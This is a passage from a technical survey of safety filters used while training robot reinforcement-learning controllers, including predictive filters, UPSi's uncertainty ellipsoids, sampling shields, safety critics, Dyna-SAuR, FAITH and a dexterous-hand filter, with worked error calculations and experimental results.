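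*Safety Filtering While Training* comes closer to protecting a robot that is still learning. Its policies trained with a predictive filter in a simulator of the Crazyflie drone, then flew a figure-eight on the real one. The filter's linear model had a much larger maximum prediction error than in the simpler simulations, so the constraints had to be soft. The filter greatly reduced violations in training but did not eliminate them, and the extra caution may have made the policies less suited to flying without it. The experimenters had to record the drone flying without the filter to obtain the linear model for the real flights.

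## Random disturbances and the growth of prediction error

The safety argument for the predictive filter assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result. This doesn't hold for real robots, because gusts push drones and walking robots' feet sometimes slip. Suppose a filter handles such disturbances well enough that the probability of failure is only 0.0001 at each step. A controller that runs 60 times a second takes 3,600 steps in a minute, so the probability of at least one failure in a minute is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁰⁰, or about 30%. To reduce this to 1%, the filter would need a failure probability of about 0.000003 per step, or about 0.00000005 to keep it at 1% for an hour.

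This calculation treats the steps as independent. If most failures cluster in a few runs, fewer runs fail. Even if the steps are not independent, the probability of a failure during the minute can't exceed 36%, the sum of the probabilities for the 3,600 steps.

### Why noise rules out a promise for ever

Suppose a drone hovers 10 cm from a wall. At every step its controller returns it to the same spot, and a gust then moves it by a random distance that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The drone hits the wall if a gust moves it more than five standard deviations toward the wall. This has a probability of about 3 in 10 million per step, so at 60 steps a second it happens once in 16 hours on average. If the drone hovers 2 cm farther away, the average time between collisions rises to more than six months, but no distance makes the risk zero.

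If the noise causes a failure with probability at least q > 0 in every state, whatever the controller does, the probability of surviving T steps is at most (1 − q)ᵀ, which approaches zero as T grows. The robot can avoid this only if it can reach a state where the noise can't cause a failure, as when a drone lands or a vehicle parks with its brakes on.

When disturbances are random, Schoellig and colleagues state guarantees only in probability or on average. A guarantee on average can be weak. One standard result bounds the mean squared distance from a target. The hovering drone satisfies this bound, with a mean of 4 cm², but still eventually hits the wall.

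Wabersich and Zeilinger's guarantee can hold for all time because their system is deterministic and only its parameters are uncertain. If the vehicle's brakes are at least as strong as the filter assumes, the filter is right at every stop, so the risk does not build up as it does with gusts, which are drawn at random at every step.

### Following the error along a plan

If the disturbances have a limit, a filter can compute the reachable set (all the states the robot might be in) after each step of a plan. It accepts the plan only if every state in these sets is safe.

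Suppose that a disturbance can tilt a balancing pole by at most 0.01 radians per step, and that any existing error grows by a factor of 1.2 per step because a leaning pole falls faster. After ten steps, the error can be as large as

0.01 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2⁹) = 0.26 radians.

| Growth factor per step | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 1.87 |
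| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the pole counts as fallen at 0.42 radians, no plan longer than 12 steps can pass the check with a factor of 1.2, even if the planned path keeps the pole exactly upright.

The factor of 1.2 applies to a robot that carries out its planned actions blindly. A real robot measures its state at every step and can correct its course, so the plan should allow for this. The usual correction rule is

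v = u + K(s − z),

where u is the planned action, z is the planned state, s is the actual state and v is the action that the robot carries out. If one unit of action changes the lean by one radian, K = −0.7 lowers the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.5, and the error never exceeds 0.02 radians. The corrections use some of the motor's power, so the filter has to keep up to 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 units in reserve when it plans.

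### Ellipsoids for a learned model

In 2018 Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues applied this approach to a learned model in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*. As Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues describe it, the method used a Gaussian process and began with data from an existing controller. It separated the planned path from a region of possible error around it, and used a linear approximation of the nonlinear dynamics to calculate how that region changes. UPSi, the filter of Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, uses the same construction with an ensemble of neural networks.

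UPSi represents the possible errors at each step as an ellipsoid around the planned state. A matrix P describes the ellipsoid's shape, and √Pᵢᵢ is its half-width along coordinate i. At the start P is zero, because the robot's initial state is known. The filter does the following calculation for each step of the plan.

It first moves the centre of the ellipsoid to the ensemble's combined prediction. Next it stretches or shrinks the ellipsoid to FPFᵀ, where the matrix F plays the part of the growth factor and already includes the corrections. It then has to add the ellipsoid N of possible noise in this step. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so UPSi uses a slightly larger one that contains it:

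(1 + 1/β)·FPFᵀ + (1 + β)·N, where β = √(tr FPFᵀ / tr N)

and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, this reduces to adding the two half-widths, as in the pole example. In more dimensions it can waste space. If one ellipse has half-widths of 1 and 0.1 and the other has 0.1 and 1, their exact sum reaches 1.1 along each axis, but the formula gives a circle with a radius of 1.42.

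The last addition covers the linearization error, the difference between the true curved dynamics and the straight-line approximation. Without corrections, and with equally strong noise everywhere, this error is at most (ℓ/2)r², where r is the largest half-width of the ellipsoid and ℓ limits how quickly the slope of the dynamics can change. Because this limit grows with the square of r, wide ellipsoids become wider still. For the pole with a growth factor of 1.2, ℓ = 1 raises the error bound after ten steps from 0.26 to 0.35, and ℓ = 5 raises it to 3.1, which is too large to be useful. With the correction rule and ℓ = 1, the bound rises only from 0.020 to 0.021.

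Wabersich and Zeilinger objected in 2018 that estimates built on such constants can be prohibitively large. The figure of 3.1 is an example. A single ℓ must cover the sharpest bend anywhere in the dynamics, so the filter's estimate is as large as that bend requires even where the dynamics are nearly straight.

All of this relies on the ensemble's predictions, which are trustworthy only in the certain set. UPSi therefore requires the whole ellipsoid and the corrected actions to stay in that set at every step of the plan. Suppose the certainty ratio must be at least 0.9 and can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. If the ellipsoid and its corrections extend 0.1 units from the planned state and action, the ratio at the centre must be at least 0.95.

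Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain every state the robot can reach, for every sequence of disturbances within the limit. The proof assumes that the ensemble is unbiased and does not underestimate the noise in the certain set. It also assumes smooth dynamics, so it does not cover a foot striking the ground. With further assumptions, they prove that a robot that starts with a safe plan will always have one. The most demanding of these further assumptions is that when the filter replans one step later, its new ellipsoids fit inside the old ones.

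### Testing the ellipsoids

To test the containment result, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues trained five networks on a simulated cart-pole whose noise grew with the angle of the pole. The theorem requires bounded noise, so they cut it off at the limits that contain 99% of a normal distribution. From one starting state, they computed the ellipsoids and simulated 100,000 runs with the correction rule on, and every run stayed inside the ellipsoids.

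This is good evidence that the formulas are right and that the networks had learned the noise well. But the test used one starting state and plenty of data, and the filter was given the true limits on the noise and on how fast the slope of the dynamics and the noise can change. The random runs also provide little evidence about the worst case. For a single quantity that moves up or down by 0.01 with equal probability at each of ten steps, the bound is 0.10, but the typical error is only about 0.03. The error reaches 0.10 in either direction in only one run out of 512 on average.

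### Training with a simplified filter

For the training experiments, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues simplified the filter, which they state breaks the formal guarantees. They dropped the allowance for linearization error and the correction rule, and required only the centre of each ellipsoid to stay in the certain set. They also added variances instead of half-widths, which makes the ellipsoids much smaller because it assumes that disturbances at different steps partly cancel. For the pole with a growth factor of 1.2, the half-width after ten steps is 0.09 radians instead of 0.26.

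The backup is also weaker. When the filter can't find a new plan, it continues with its previous one, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's does. But the terminal safe set grows during training, and the known controller may not work everywhere in the enlarged set. The filter therefore doesn't fall back on that controller if the old plan runs out, and instead lets the learning policy's action through unchecked.

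Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues trained policies with UPSi on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone with a 12-dimensional state, using 8 random seeds for each. The policies earned about as much reward as the same learning algorithm did without a filter. UPSi caused fewer violations than X-MPSC, the earlier ensemble filter of Gronauer and colleagues, and the gap was wider on the cart-pole and the drone. They attribute the difference to UPSi's certain set, since X-MPSC has nothing to stop it from exploiting errors in its model.

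| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of predicted states inside the ellipsoid | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Steps with no plan in training, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps with no plan in training, X-MPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions that UPSi changed after training | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Average time per decision, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.3–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

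The ranges run from the lowest to the highest value among the seeds. UPSi changed nearly all of the drone's actions, although many of these changes may have been tiny.

The drone's 40% setting is stricter than the pendulum's 70%. Most of the states outside the drone's ellipsoid are there because of small deviations in many coordinates at once, but the task limits only the roll and pitch angles, to 10° either way. For each angle alone, the ellipsoid leaves a margin of 3.2 standard deviations, which a normally distributed error exceeds in a given direction only 0.07% of the time. The pendulum's 70%, in two dimensions, corresponds to a margin of 1.6 standard deviations, which such an error exceeds in a given direction 6% of the time.

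Stricter settings restrict the robot more when the state has many dimensions. To contain 99% of normally distributed states, an ellipsoid needs a half-width of 2.6 standard deviations in one dimension and 5.1 in twelve. A filter set to 99% would have to keep the drone's roll angle much farther from the limit, although the extra width comes from the number of dimensions and not from greater uncertainty about the roll angle.

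The comparison with X-MPSC somewhat favours UPSi, because Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues searched many combinations of settings for UPSi but gave X-MPSC the settings reported as best in its own paper. On a real robot, such a search would also cause failures, because each combination needs a separate training run. The drone's filter takes 10 seconds or more per decision, which is at least 500 times too slow for a controller that runs 50 times a second.

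### Counting failures in imagined runs

A filter can avoid the geometry by simulating many possible futures and counting how many end badly. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call their version a shield. It uses a world model, a dynamics model that works on compressed sensor readings.

When the policy proposes an action, the shield simulates that action and the policy's next ones in the world model, for 15 steps in all. It repeats this 512 times with different random draws. The model also predicts the penalty for failures, which the shield uses to determine whether each simulated run was safe. If at least 99% of the runs were safe, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a backup policy trained in the same model to minimize the expected penalty takes over.

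The shield predicts 15 steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of the cost after that. It trains two such estimates and uses the lower one, which makes the shield less cautious and more likely to let a dangerous action through.

The imagined runs follow the policy that is still learning, so the shield checks whether that policy would become unsafe without intervention. Suppose the policy drives the vehicle at the wall at 2 m/s and never brakes, and each step lasts 0.1 s. A shield that simulates 30 steps takes over when the vehicle is 6 m from the wall, although it could stop within 2 m. A shield that simulates only five steps takes over at 1 m, which is too late. Schoellig and colleagues describe an alternative, model predictive shielding, which simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy. It would let the vehicle approach to about 2 m from the wall, because it checks whether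 the backup policy could still stop in time.

The number of runs needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of unsafe runs is within ε of the model's true failure probability if the number of runs m satisfies

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the formula gives 738 runs. It doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so 738 runs are enough whether the robot is a cart-pole or a humanoid, which is an advantage over grids and ellipsoids.

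### A failure rate in the model

The 738 runs measure how often the policy fails in the model, which may be very different from how often it fails in the real world. Suppose the vehicle's brakes deliver 0.7 m/s², but the model has learned a value of 1.0 m/s². If the policy starts braking 2.1 m from the wall at 2 m/s, the vehicle stops in time in all 738 imagined runs, so the estimated probability of failure is zero. The real vehicle needs 2.86 m to stop and crashes every time. A million more imagined runs would narrow the confidence interval but leave the incorrect estimate at zero.

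Goodall and Belardinelli prove a second result that allows for model error, but it raises the number of runs to 2,951 and requires the model to be nearly correct in every state. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) gives the accuracy condition for continuous states. If the noise is normally distributed and the model has learned its standard deviation correctly, the predicted mean may be wrong by at most ε/n standard deviations, where n is the number of steps predicted ahead. For ε = 0.05 and n = 30, that is 0.0017 standard deviations. If the noise in the vehicle's speed has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, the model has to predict the mean speed to within 0.0003 m/s. Less noise makes the condition even stricter, because narrower distributions overlap less for the same difference in means.

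They call this assumption quite strong and suggest it may only need to hold in states that matter for safety. Their experiments also used fewer runs than the theorem suggests. They tolerated a failure probability of 10% and allowed for an estimation error of 0.09, which together give the 99% threshold. With 512 runs, the simpler theorem gives this result with 99.95% confidence if the model is perfect, but the theorem that allows for model error gives it with only 75% confidence.

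Even with a perfect model, if every successive stretch of 30 steps carried a 10% risk, the robot would get through a minute of 3,600 steps only about three times in a million. The actual risk should be lower because the shield checks again at every step and can still switch to the backup, but the theorem doesn't bound the risk over a whole run.

### What sampling achieved in training

Goodall and Belardinelli first tested the shield on five Atari games, with rules such as not crashing the car. In all five, the shielded agent broke the rules less often during training than the same agent without a shield. Violations fell from 427,476 to 10,936 in one game, but only from 167,933 to 132,147 in another. They trained each agent once per game, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

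The 2024 paper gives better evidence for robots. It tests simulated vehicles that have to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with five repetitions per task. The shielded agents, which also learned from a penalty for violations, broke the constraints at most about half as often as an agent that relied on a penalty alone. On the easiest task, they averaged 9,354 violations in a million frames, compared with 24,996. They also learned more slowly and earned less reward (17.3 compared with 19.2 on that task).

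The shielded agents still violated the constraints in nearly 1% of frames. That is over 90 times the rate of 0.0001 per step, which already gives a 30% chance of failure per minute. The number of separate incidents is probably lower, because a vehicle can spend many frames in the same hazard. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their method offers few guarantees early in training, when the model, the cost estimates and the backup policy have learned very little.

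Later work by the same researchers, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), returns to Gaussian processes. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues group this work with methods that allow rigorous reachable sets but are hard to scale to large datasets.

### Rare events, delays and lasting gusts

A filter based on reachable sets is conservative because it gives equal weight to every disturbance within the limit. It keeps the robot away from an edge because of a gust that might come once a year. A sampling filter weighs each outcome by its probability in the model, so it lets the robot use more of the available space.

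The same property makes sampling poor at detecting rare events. If one run in 10,000 ends in a crash, a sample of 738 runs contains no crash 93% of the time. To estimate the failure probability to within 0.001, the shield would need 1.8 million runs for every action. If all 738 runs are safe, the 3/n rule gives a tighter upper bound than Hoeffding's inequality, about 0.4%, but that is still 40 times the actual rate. Reachable sets cover a rare gust if the designer sets the disturbance limit high enough. Neither method helps if the disturbance limit or the sampled noise comes from recordings that don't contain the event. A disturbance that occurs once in 100,000 steps is missing from 30,000 recorded steps about 74% of the time.

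Delays weaken the corrections that keep reachable sets small. Suppose that the pole's commands take effect three steps late, as they do with a delay of 50 milliseconds at 60 steps a second. Each disturbance then grows by a factor of 1.2 three times before any correction can reach it. Even a perfect correction rule can't keep the error below

0.01 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + 1.2³) = 0.054 radians,

compared with 0.01 without the delay. A sampling filter needs no such calculation, because a model that keeps track of the waiting commands reproduces their effect in every imagined run. If the model ignores them, both kinds of filter will mistake the delayed effects for noise.

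Noise is also often correlated, so a disturbance at one step makes a similar one more likely at the next. A gust of wind, for example, can push a drone in the same direction for a second or more. Suppose that wind shifts a drone left or right by 1 cm at each of ten steps, and that a wall is 10 cm to its right. The drone touches the wall in one run out of 1,024 if the direction is random at every step, but in one run out of two if a single gust keeps its direction for all ten steps. In both cases, half of the recorded shifts are to the left and half to the right. A model trained on single steps and sampled independently at each step will therefore predict a collision in one run out of 1,024 even when gusts last all ten steps, and simulating more runs in the filter will not correct the error.

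UPSi's full theorem covers lasting gusts because it allows every sequence of disturbances within the limit. The simplified version used in training loses this protection because it adds variances. In the example, its ellipsoid would extend only 3.2 cm after ten steps, and the drone would leave it whenever the gust lasted. Goodall and Belardinelli's world model has a memory of earlier steps, so it could in principle learn that gusts persist, if the recordings contain enough of them. An engineer can check for this problem by comparing the model's successive errors on recordings it wasn't trained on. If errors of the same sign tend to follow one another, the predicted spread over many steps is probably too small.

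## Learned filters for robots with many dimensions

The filters described so far do most of their computation while the robot waits for a command, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of dimensions. UPSi took an average of 10 seconds or more per decision for a drone with a 12-dimensional state. An engineer can instead train a neural network in advance to predict whether an action will lead to failure, or to correct the action directly. The robot then only has to evaluate the network, which takes milliseconds even with dozens of joints. But the network needs many examples of failure to learn from, and these have to come from the robot itself, a learned model or a simulator.

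### Predicting failure from experience

A safety critic is a function Q(s, a) that estimates how likely the robot is to fail if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. It needs no dynamics model, because it can learn from recorded steps through the recursion

Q(s, a) = average of [ c + (1 − c) · γ · Q(s′, a′) ].

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action, and c is 1 if s′ is in the failure set and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ makes later failures count for less. If the robot is certain to fail at the nth step from now, Q is γⁿ⁻¹.

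Suppose a policy drives the vehicle at the wall at 2 m/s without braking, each step lasts 0.1 s, and a filter takes over when Q exceeds 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the filter takes over 22 steps before the collision, when the vehicle is 4.4 m from the wall and can easily stop. With γ = 0.7, it takes over only seven steps before, at 1.4 m, when the collision is already unavoidable. The discount factor and the threshold therefore have to suit the robot's stopping distance, which the designer may not know.

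A critic is least reliable for actions that the recordings rarely contain, and an exploring robot proposes many of those. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore train their critic to overestimate the risk of unfamiliar actions. Their training loss raises the estimate for actions that the current policy favours and lowers it for actions in the recordings. In a single update, minimizing this loss gives

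Q = target + α(p/q − 1),

where the target is the right-hand side of the recursion, p is the probability that the policy picks the action, q is the action's share of the recordings in that state, and α is a weight that the designer chooses. If α is 0.1 and the policy picks an action half the time, but only 10% of the recordings contain it, the estimate rises by 0.4. If the recordings contain it half the time too, the estimate doesn't change.

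In theory, the program draws actions from the policy until it finds one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. In practice, it draws 100 actions and executes the one with the lowest estimate, even if that estimate is above the threshold.

The proof bounds the failure probability of each updated policy by the permitted rate plus several error terms, the largest of which is usually

√(2δ) · γ · e / (1 − γ)².

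Here δ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and e is the largest change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the term equals 1,400e. For the term to stay below 0.03, e can be no more than about 0.00002, unless the critic overestimates risk by enough to compensate. The bound will often exceed 1, and then it guarantees nothing.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on five simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it, and in another, a four-legged Laikago robot had to walk without falling. The method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. The robots still failed early in training even when the permitted failure rate was zero, and the failure rate took about 500 runs to fall below the limit. The researchers acknowledge that some failures are inevitable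 in their setting, because the critic's only information about danger is whether the robot has just failed.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, moves some of these failures to before training, because its critic learns from the staged violations in its seed data. It also uses a task policy, which is trained only to maximize reward, and a separate recovery policy. When the estimated probability of failure crosses a threshold, the recovery policy takes over and tries to bring the robot back to safety, and then the task policy resumes. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method, a single policy serves both purposes.

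*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) compares Recovery RL with a more cautious family of algorithms, in which the safe set contains only states from which the robot has already completed the task. The robot may explore outside that set as long as it can probably return. Recovery RL's safe set is much larger because it contains every state with a low estimated risk. This gives the robot more freedom, but an error in the critic can put a dangerous state inside the set.

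Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, two of which involved frequent contact with objects, and on a physical robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles. Recovery RL outperformed five earlier methods on every task, although on the physical robot its advantage in successes per violation was near the low end of the range in simulation.

### Practising failure in the learned model

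Dyna-SAuR, the method of Eisele and colleagues, trains its filter entirely in imagined runs, where a walker can fall thousands of times without damage.

Each round of training has the following steps.

1. The program fits its ensemble of networks to all the recordings.
2. It trains a filter in imagined runs, until the average length of the test runs in the model stops increasing.
3. It trains a task policy behind the filter, using both imagined runs and 40,000 steps in the real environment.
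4. It adds the new steps to the recordings and starts again.

The new recordings enlarge the certain set, so the next filter can allow more actions. The program trains the filter and the task policy from scratch in every round, because a network that continues training from its old weights may stay too close to what it learned early on.

The filter is itself the product of reinforcement learning, with its own reward. It earns 1 for every step in which the imagined robot is safe and within the certain set. If the robot fails or leaves the certain set, the filter receives −1/(1 − γ) and the run ends. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is −100. A run that ends after T steps has a total discounted reward of

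(1 − 2γᵀ) / (1 − γ),

which ranges from −100 for an immediate failure to almost 100 for a very long run. An engineer can convert the filter's estimate of this total into a minimum for the average time to failure. An estimate of 0 corresponds to at least 69 steps and an estimate of 90 to at least 298. These times apply to the model, and to the real robot only as far as the model and the estimate are accurate.

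This reward alone does not train the filter to allow more than a few very safe actions. Eisele and colleagues therefore subtract a small penalty that grows with the share of actions the filter blocks. Removing the penalty lowered the reward on both the cart-pole and the walker. The cart-pole stayed safe, but the walker failed more often.

### A half-space of allowed actions

In each state, the filter divides the possible actions into two parts with a flat boundary and allows only those on one side. For a robot with one motor, the boundary is a single number, and for two motors it is a line across a square. The filter allows an action a if

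w·a ≥ b,

where w gives the direction of the safe side and b sets the position of the boundary. If the policy proposes a refused action, the robot executes the nearest allowed one.

The filter network doesn't output w and b directly. It outputs a list u with one number per motor and a length |u| between 0 and 1, from which the program computes

w = u/|u| and b = (2|u| − 1)(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The direction of u is the safe direction, and its length sets how strict the filter is. A length close to 0 allows nearly every action, and a length close to 1 blocks nearly every action. Suppose each motor accepts commands between −1 and 1 and u is (0.48, 0.36). Its length is 0.6, so w is (0.8, 0.6) and b is 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28. If the policy proposes (−0.5, 0.3), w·a is −0.22, which is 0.5 below b. The program adds 0.5w to the proposed action, and the robot executes (−0.1, 0.6).

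DH-RL, an earlier method, learned w and b directly, which makes the search harder because doubling both gives the same boundary, and many combinations give a boundary that lies entirely outside the range of possible commands. In Eisele and colleagues' encoding, every u gives a different boundary that crosses this range. With DH-RL's encoding, Dyna-SAuR couldn't learn a reliable filter for the cart-pole, and on the walker it had the most failures and the lowest reward of all the variants they tried.

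If the dynamics are control-affine, as Cheng and colleagues' barrier filter also requires, a flat boundary describes the safe actions exactly. Otherwise it may fit badly. For example, a car heading for a post may be able to avoid it by steering hard left or hard right. With one steering command, a half-space that excludes going straight also excludes one of these two ways around the post. A half-space also can't restrict a motor to moderate commands if full power in either direction is dangerous.

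Because the number of imagined runs is limited, the program starts most of them from the states that matter most. For the cart-pole, it starts 5% of the runs from normal starting states and 65% from states in runs that earned a high reward, where an overly strict filter would do the most harm. The other 30% start 10 to 50 steps before an earlier imagined failure, when the filter can probably still prevent it. In half of the runs, the proposed actions come from the latest task policy with added noise, and in the other half they are pure noise. A reachability grid, by contrast, covers all states equally, including the vast majority that the robot will never visit.

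### Results on the cart-pole and the walker

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation with ten random seeds per task. In the cart-pole task, the cart has to reach a goal 4.1 units from the centre of the track, which ends 4.8 units from the centre, without letting the pole lean too far. The cart gets there fastest by approaching the end of the track at speed and braking late. In the walker task, a robot with six motors and a 17-dimensional state has to walk forward without falling or jumping too high. Once the robot is in the air, no action can stop it from exceeding the height limit, so the filter has to act before it takes off.

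Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other methods on both tasks. On the cart-pole, it failed at most once each time it was trained. A round of 40,000 steps contains at least 80 runs, so one failure in five rounds is a rate of at most 0.25% per run.

The comparison is fair in one respect, because the two methods that couldn't use the seed data trained for the same number of steps before Eisele and colleagues started counting their failures. But none of the three is a strong competitor on safety during training. PPO-Lagrangian limits only the expected cost, DH-RL learns its filter by interacting with a simulator, and Infoprop-Dyna has no safety mechanism. Comparing with UPSi on the cart-pole would have been more informative, because UPSi also uses an ensemble to make training safer.

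Infoprop-Dyna, which learns from the same kind of model but has no filter, earned more reward than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks. Among the methods with a safety mechanism, Dyna-SAuR earned the most on the cart-pole and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker.

On the cart-pole, the certain set started far from the goal and expanded until it included the goal, and the reward rose with it. On the walker, the certain set grew less and the reward stayed nearly flat from round to round, though the robot still learned a walking gait that wasn't in the seed data. Eisele and colleagues regard the slow expansion in high dimensions as a limitation, and suggest deliberately sending the robot to places where the model would learn most.

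The half-space may be part of the reason. To allow half of the combinations of six motor commands in some state, the filter needs a model whose predictions are certain for every one of them, even though the walker will use only a few. Eisele and colleagues haven't tested the method on hardware. On a real walker, the uncounted falls during the 4 million seed steps could do more damage than the filter later prevents.

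### A humanoid that falls away from people

If a good simulator exists, a filter can be trained there without seed data from the robot. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained such a filter for a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints. The robot has to keep every part of its body out of regions that people might occupy, but it may fall elsewhere.

Their critic predicts how far the robot will enter a protected region at the worst moment. Let h(s) be the depth of the deepest body part inside the region, with a negative sign if the whole body is outside. The critic should satisfy

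Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi reachability update with the sign reversed and no disturbance. Its values are learned from simulated steps instead of computed on a grid. A negative value means some sequence of later actions would keep the robot out of unsafe states. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic instead evaluates the current policy, so it can rate a harmless action as unsafe just because the policy would follow it with a bad one.

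Finding the minimum over all actions of 29 joints would take too long, so a second network, the backup actor, learns to propose the least harmful action. A third network is the filter itself. It receives the state and the proposed action and outputs the action to execute. Its training minimizes

(size of the correction)² + λ · max{0, Q + margin}.

If the proposed action is safe, leaving it unchanged makes both terms zero. If it is unsafe, a large λ leads the filter to change it just enough to make it safe. When no action is safe, the same formula leads the filter towards the one with the least predicted harm, so the robot doesn't need a separate emergency mode. An ideal filter would choose an action whose predicted harm exceeds the minimum by at most D²/λ, where D is the greatest distance between two possible actions. If each command ranges from −1 to 1, D² is 4 for one joint and 116 for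 29 joints, so λ has to be 29 times as large to give the same bound.

Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with a barrier filter that models the robot as a point moving at a commanded velocity. In the first task, the robot walked near protected regions, and in the second, it was also pushed at the start. Each number in the table comes from 4,096 simulated runs, and the barrier filter's three settings range from most to least cautious.

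| Controller | Walking: safe runs | Walking: reward | After a push: safe runs | After a push: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier filter, setting 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier filter, setting 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 |
| Barrier filter, setting 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

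In the walking task, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. It had about 2 unsafe runs, while the barrier filter had about 12 at the same reward. This is a real but modest gain over a much simpler method. After a push, FAITH was safer than the most cautious barrier filter by less than one percentage point, which could be chance, and it earned about 30% less reward. But the robot behaves differently with FAITH. When the push is too strong, it gives up its balance and falls away from the protected region while protecting its head and hands. In runs where every controller failed, the robot entered the region by 0.153 on average with FAITH, compared with 0.165 to 0.175 with the barrier filter and 0.253 without a filter.

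The results depend on the details of training. On a simple test problem, keeping a point mass between two limits, FAITH was safe in all runs that started from recoverable states. With a quarter of the usual maximum λ, almost none of them were safe. When Zhang and colleagues removed the practice runs in which the backup actor controls the robot, the share of safe runs fell to 84% on average and varied widely between seeds. Without those practice runs, the critic has to evaluate the backup actor's actions without data on their results.

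They also demonstrated the controller on a real G1. After a light push, the robot recovered its balance while staying clear of a stack of boxes, and after a harder push, it fell away from the boxes. They didn't measure how often this works.

### A hand that corrects every action

Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, provide much better evidence from hardware. Their robot hand has 16 joints and must move an object through a series of target positions and orientations without dropping it. They trained a task policy in a simulator and froze it. They then trained a filter that adds a correction δ to each of the policy's actions, using a design adapted from ResSafe, a filter for humanoids.

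The filter has no explicit prediction of failure and no threshold. At each step until the object falls, it earns

1 / (1 + w·|δ|²/16),

where |δ|² is the sum of the squared corrections to the joints. With w = 0.5, a correction of 0.2 to every joint reduces the reward for that step by only 2%, while a drop ends all future reward. Small corrections are therefore worthwhile even if they only slightly reduce the chance of a drop. The weight w is an input to the network and varies during training, so an operator can adjust it later without retraining. A value of 0 lets the filter intervene freely, and a higher value keeps it closer to the task policy.

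Training the filter took about four hours, compared with 28 hours or more for the task policy. On the real hand, the filter adds less than 2 milliseconds to each decision, and the hand needs only 20 decisions a second.

Chuang and colleagues tested the hand on 4,800 goals over 13.3 hours, with a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife and a wineglass, in six wrist orientations. When a motion-capture system tracked the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, but the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. When the hand relied on a depth camera, the filter reduced drops from 88 to 46, and the share of goals reached fell from 71.8% to 66.7%.

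The reduction from 16 drops to 4 is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because there were only 20 drops. If the drops were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 22% to 94%.

In simulation, Chuang and colleagues also compared their filter with learned Hamilton–Jacobi filters, which use a critic like FAITH's. With the rubber duck, their filter cut the share of goals that ended in a drop from 9.1% to 4.5%, and the hand still reached 91.3% of its goals. With a Hamilton–Jacobi filter that had a similar drop rate, 4.8%, the hand reached only 82.0%. They suggest this is because drops are hard to anticipate. An object that seems firmly gripped can slip after a barely visible finger movement, and a filter based on a critic does nothing until the critic detects the danger. Their filter doesn't need such a warning because it corrects every action slightly.

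The filter was less useful in tasks unlike its training. In one set of trials, the hand had to pick up and flip a wineglass, screw in a lightbulb, or pick up a duck and set it upright. It succeeded in 18 of 25 trials without the filter and 12 of 25 with it. The difference could be due to chance, but a filter that has learned to hold on firmly may well interfere when the task requires letting go. The filter helped when the arm swung quickly, although the training didn't include that either. The hand kept hold of the object in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 of 40 without it. In 3 of 10 trials with the most difficult lightbulb position, however, the filter kept the bulb in the hand by preventing the turning that the task required.

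### What the simulator has to get right

The training failures for FAITH and the hand's filter happened in a simulator, where they used only computing time, so safety on the real robot depends on how closely the simulator matches it. To address this, Chuang and colleagues fitted a detailed model of the hand's motors to test-bench measurements and measured the delays in the sensors and commands. They also randomly varied friction, mass and other properties during training so that the policy would cope with a range of possible hands.

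With the depth camera, the task policy reached 84% of its wineglass goals in simulation but only 50% on the real hand, probably because its estimates of the glass's position were sometimes far off. The filter also helped least there, reducing drops only from 51 to 40. Without the wineglass, it reduced them from 37 to 6. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't measured how sensor noise and delays affect FAITH.

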